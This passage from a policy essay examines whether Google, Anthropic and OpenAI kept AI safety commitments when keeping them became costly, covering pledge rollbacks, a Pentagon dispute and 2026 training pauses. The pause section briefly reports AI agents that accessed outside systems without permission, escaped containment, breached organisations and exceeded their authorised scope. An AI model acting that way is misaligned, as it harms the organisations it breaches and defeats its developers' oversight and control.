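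None of the studies measured what the companies were doing before they signed, or compared them with similar companies that didn't sign, so the results don't show whether the promises made a difference. The White House signatories scored 53% on average, but without the promises they might have scored, for example, 40%, or the same 53%.

Frontier AI has nothing like the emissions data that let King and Lenox compare chemical firms inside and outside Responsible Care. It also has few developers, and the ones that didn't sign in 2023 make poor comparisons. xAI and Mistral AI, for example, were only months old. Researchers might do better to compare a company's practices before and after it signs, including both practices the promise covers and similar ones it doesn't. For the White House Accord, they would need to know which controls and auditors its six signatories already had before 29 September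 2026.

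## What companies did when a principle became costly

The audits of the White House and Seoul promises show what companies published, but few of those promises forced a company to give up a contract or let a rival get ahead. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each publicly faced a choice between keeping a principle and avoiding such a loss, and they responded differently.

### Google's pledge on weapons

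Google published its *AI Principles* in June 2018, after employees had protested against Project Maven. The principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

The pledge still allowed a lot of military work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at the time that the company would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to Inquirer's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*. The largest known cost was the Pentagon cloud contract that Google declined to bid for that October. Google cited its principles but also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it might not have won the contract anyway.

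In February 2025 Google removed the whole list. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, which promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. A contract to build a weapon would have clearly breached the old text, but under the new one Google could build the weapon and argue that its oversight was appropriate. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the campaign group EPIC similarly called the new language vague and the change a broken promise.

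Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post that described a global competition for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape, Fortune (2025) reported. They also wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. This is a reason to supply democratic armies, but it doesn't explain why Google also dropped its limit on surveillance, which had ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms.

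The strongest other explanation is that Google wanted the sales. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, so Google was leaving a growing market to its rivals. Politics may also have mattered. AFP noted, in a report carried by Fortune, that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. But the commercial motive predated the election.

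### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show what the company put in its place:

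| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" | No promise to pause without a significant lead |
| Role of competitors | A warning that Anthropic might revise its commitments if others made none | A separate appendix of commitments related to competitors |
| Evidence for outsiders | Capability levels with required safeguards | A safety roadmap, risk reports and external review |

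The old wording comes from PC Gamer. The new version usefully adds published risk reports, which outside reviewers can dispute, as METR did that spring. But reviewers can only criticise, whereas the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop.

People disagree about how much the old policy had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, someone closely involved with the policy points out that Anthropic could always revise it. The text had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the promise was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post cited an earlier statement that developers would delay their models "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this had meant only when other developers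 were delaying too.

Anthropic didn't break the letter of its policy, which allowed revision. But a safety promise with an exception for competition protects the public least when competition is most intense, and readers who missed the exception thought the promise was much stronger than it was.

Anthropic's stated reason, as PC Gamer summarises it, was that a pause would be pointless while everybody else was moving ahead quickly. In the two-company example, a company would reason this way if it thought its rival would probably drop the promise. However, Anthropic gave up the pledge because of a disadvantage it expected, and the old policy is not known to have ever forced it to pause.

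Anthropic may have expected that the rule would soon require it to pause. Six weeks after the change, it announced Mythos, which was far better at hacking than earlier models. A company about to finish such a model has an unusually strong reason to remove a rule that might stop it. This evidence is circumstantial, since nothing public shows that Mythos would have triggered a pause. California's SB 53 is another possible explanation for the change.

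### Anthropic's refusal to the defence department

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Dario Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, to discuss two limits that Anthropic would not drop. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for using Claude had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract with the department include an "any lawful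 use" clause.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods, to obtain Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that surveillance law had not caught up. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence and had offered to help make them more reliable. Anthropic could therefore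 drop this second limit as the technology improves, without breaking its word.

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

The refusal was expensive for Anthropic, but it didn't cripple the company. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they stood in full, could eliminate 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The estimate of billions is the company's own, though, and is for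 a ban that the California court blocked within a month. Anthropic later raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

Anthropic said that removing the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The strongest other explanation for its refusal is reputation. Amodei had already defended his position in an essay and a newspaper interview, so giving in would have been a very public retreat. It could also have upset staff, several of whom praised the refusal, according to Common Dreams. The refusal was still real, but these motives suggest that Anthropic might have found it easier to give way in private.

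The dispute was also more about who decides how the department may use Claude than about any planned use. The department has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Lin notes that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company couldn't see how the department used Claude or enforce the terms technically. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* gives the best argument for the government, which is that decisions about war should rest with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or limit a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't want to sabotage anything.

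The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic. She also doubted that the department regarded Anthropic as a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael had written to Amodei about the contract, "we are very close here".

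On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

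The department can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

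The appeals court majority rejected Anthropic's argument that a designation requires malice, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Another developer that openly limits what its models may do for the department could therefore be designated too.

In this case, the government penalized a company for keeping a principle, although this debate usually treats government pressure as a way to make companies keep their principles. In the first version of the two-company example, a company that keeps its promise when its rival doesn't gets 2. If a government penalty lowers this to −2, the company has to be about 78% sure that its rival will keep the promise, up from 60%, for keeping its own to be the better choice.

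The department could punish Anthropic partly because it had alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two limits, blacklisting them all would have left the armed forces without a frontier model. Google's 2018 principles would have made it hard for the company to accept "any lawful use", but Google had removed them by then.

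### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their own work in 2026, after their AI agents accessed outside systems without permission during tests or training. Much of the work they held back involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

| Company | What it held back | When | Whether it has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
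| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks in summer 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | From late September | Apparently, by late November |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead |
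| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations run by outsiders | Summer 2026 | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in summer 2026 | Apparently |

OpenAI described the first two pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would end the September pause only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The exact date the pause ended is unclear, but OpenAI was writing about it as a past event by 30 November, two weeks after launching GPT-6.2 Astra.

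OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can explain part of its restraint in August. Under the 2025 version, a model rated "Critical" needs safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its strengthened controls. The pause was close to what the framework was written to bring about. But OpenAI had learned of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack less than three weeks earlier, and without that shock it might have thought a narrower response was enough.

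The September pause looks even more like a response to an incident. It came within days of a new containment failure and covered far more activity than a rule about one dangerous capability would require. OpenAI also had a legal reason to stop, because continuing to train after another escape would have made accusations like those in California's later lawsuit harder to answer.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than most delays, because the company had planned to release the model in October. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A safety principle could justify shelving it, but so could ordinary commercial caution, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also signed the White House Accord the day after the report, and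 releasing the model so soon afterwards would have been awkward. If GPT-6.2 Astra was effectively its replacement, customers waited only a few weeks longer.

Anthropic's pauses came about six months after it dropped its general pledge to pause, so the pledge can't explain them. Anthropic most likely paused because it had found specific faults in its testing and needed time to fix them. It had also just disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, so carrying on unchanged would have damaged its reputation.

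OpenAI's September pause apparently did the company little lasting competitive harm, since GPT-6.2 Astra still reached second place on the Artificial Analysis index. These pauses show that leading developers can stop for weeks when they have a concrete problem to solve. They are much weaker evidence of whether a developer would wait a year over a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

### Which promises last

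Anthropic's two decisions in February 2026 make the most useful comparison because the same leaders made them within days of each other. Under the pledge to pause, Anthropic could have had to wait indefinitely and lose its place at the frontier. The two military limits threatened a lot of revenue, but mostly from one group of customers. Companies plausibly keep promises more readily when they can estimate the worst consequences of keeping them.

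Google's weapons pledge also affected only one group of customers, and Google still dropped it, so a limited cost isn't enough to make a company keep a principle. It may also matter that Google changed its text at a time of its own choosing, whereas Anthropic faced a public ultimatum and could not give in unnoticed. Both of Anthropic's military limits were also specific enough for outsiders to see whether the company had dropped them, while a promise to take "appropriate" care would have been much easier to reinterpret.

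Anthropic has held to its refusal for only about nine months, which also makes it hard to tell whether the refusal will last. Nine months after making its pledge, Google had already given up its bid for the cloud contract and would have looked like a company that keeps its promises, but the pledge ended after more than six and a half years.

A larger problem is that these cases came to light because they were newsworthy. Suppose 100 promises became costly and companies kept 80 of them. If journalists reported half of the broken promises but only one in 20 of the kept ones, readers would hear about ten broken promises and four kept ones, and would conclude that companies break 71% of costly promises rather than 20%. The error could also go the other way if companies publicise the costly promises they keep and hide the ones they break. Three companies and a handful of decisions are too few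 to show which error is larger.

The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a promise's wording, how hard it was to keep, or public attention. Researchers could do better by listing every dated promise from each frontier developer now, before anyone knows which will become hard to keep, and then following all of them. They would need to record quiet revisions and promises kept without incident as carefully as lawsuits and cancelled launches.
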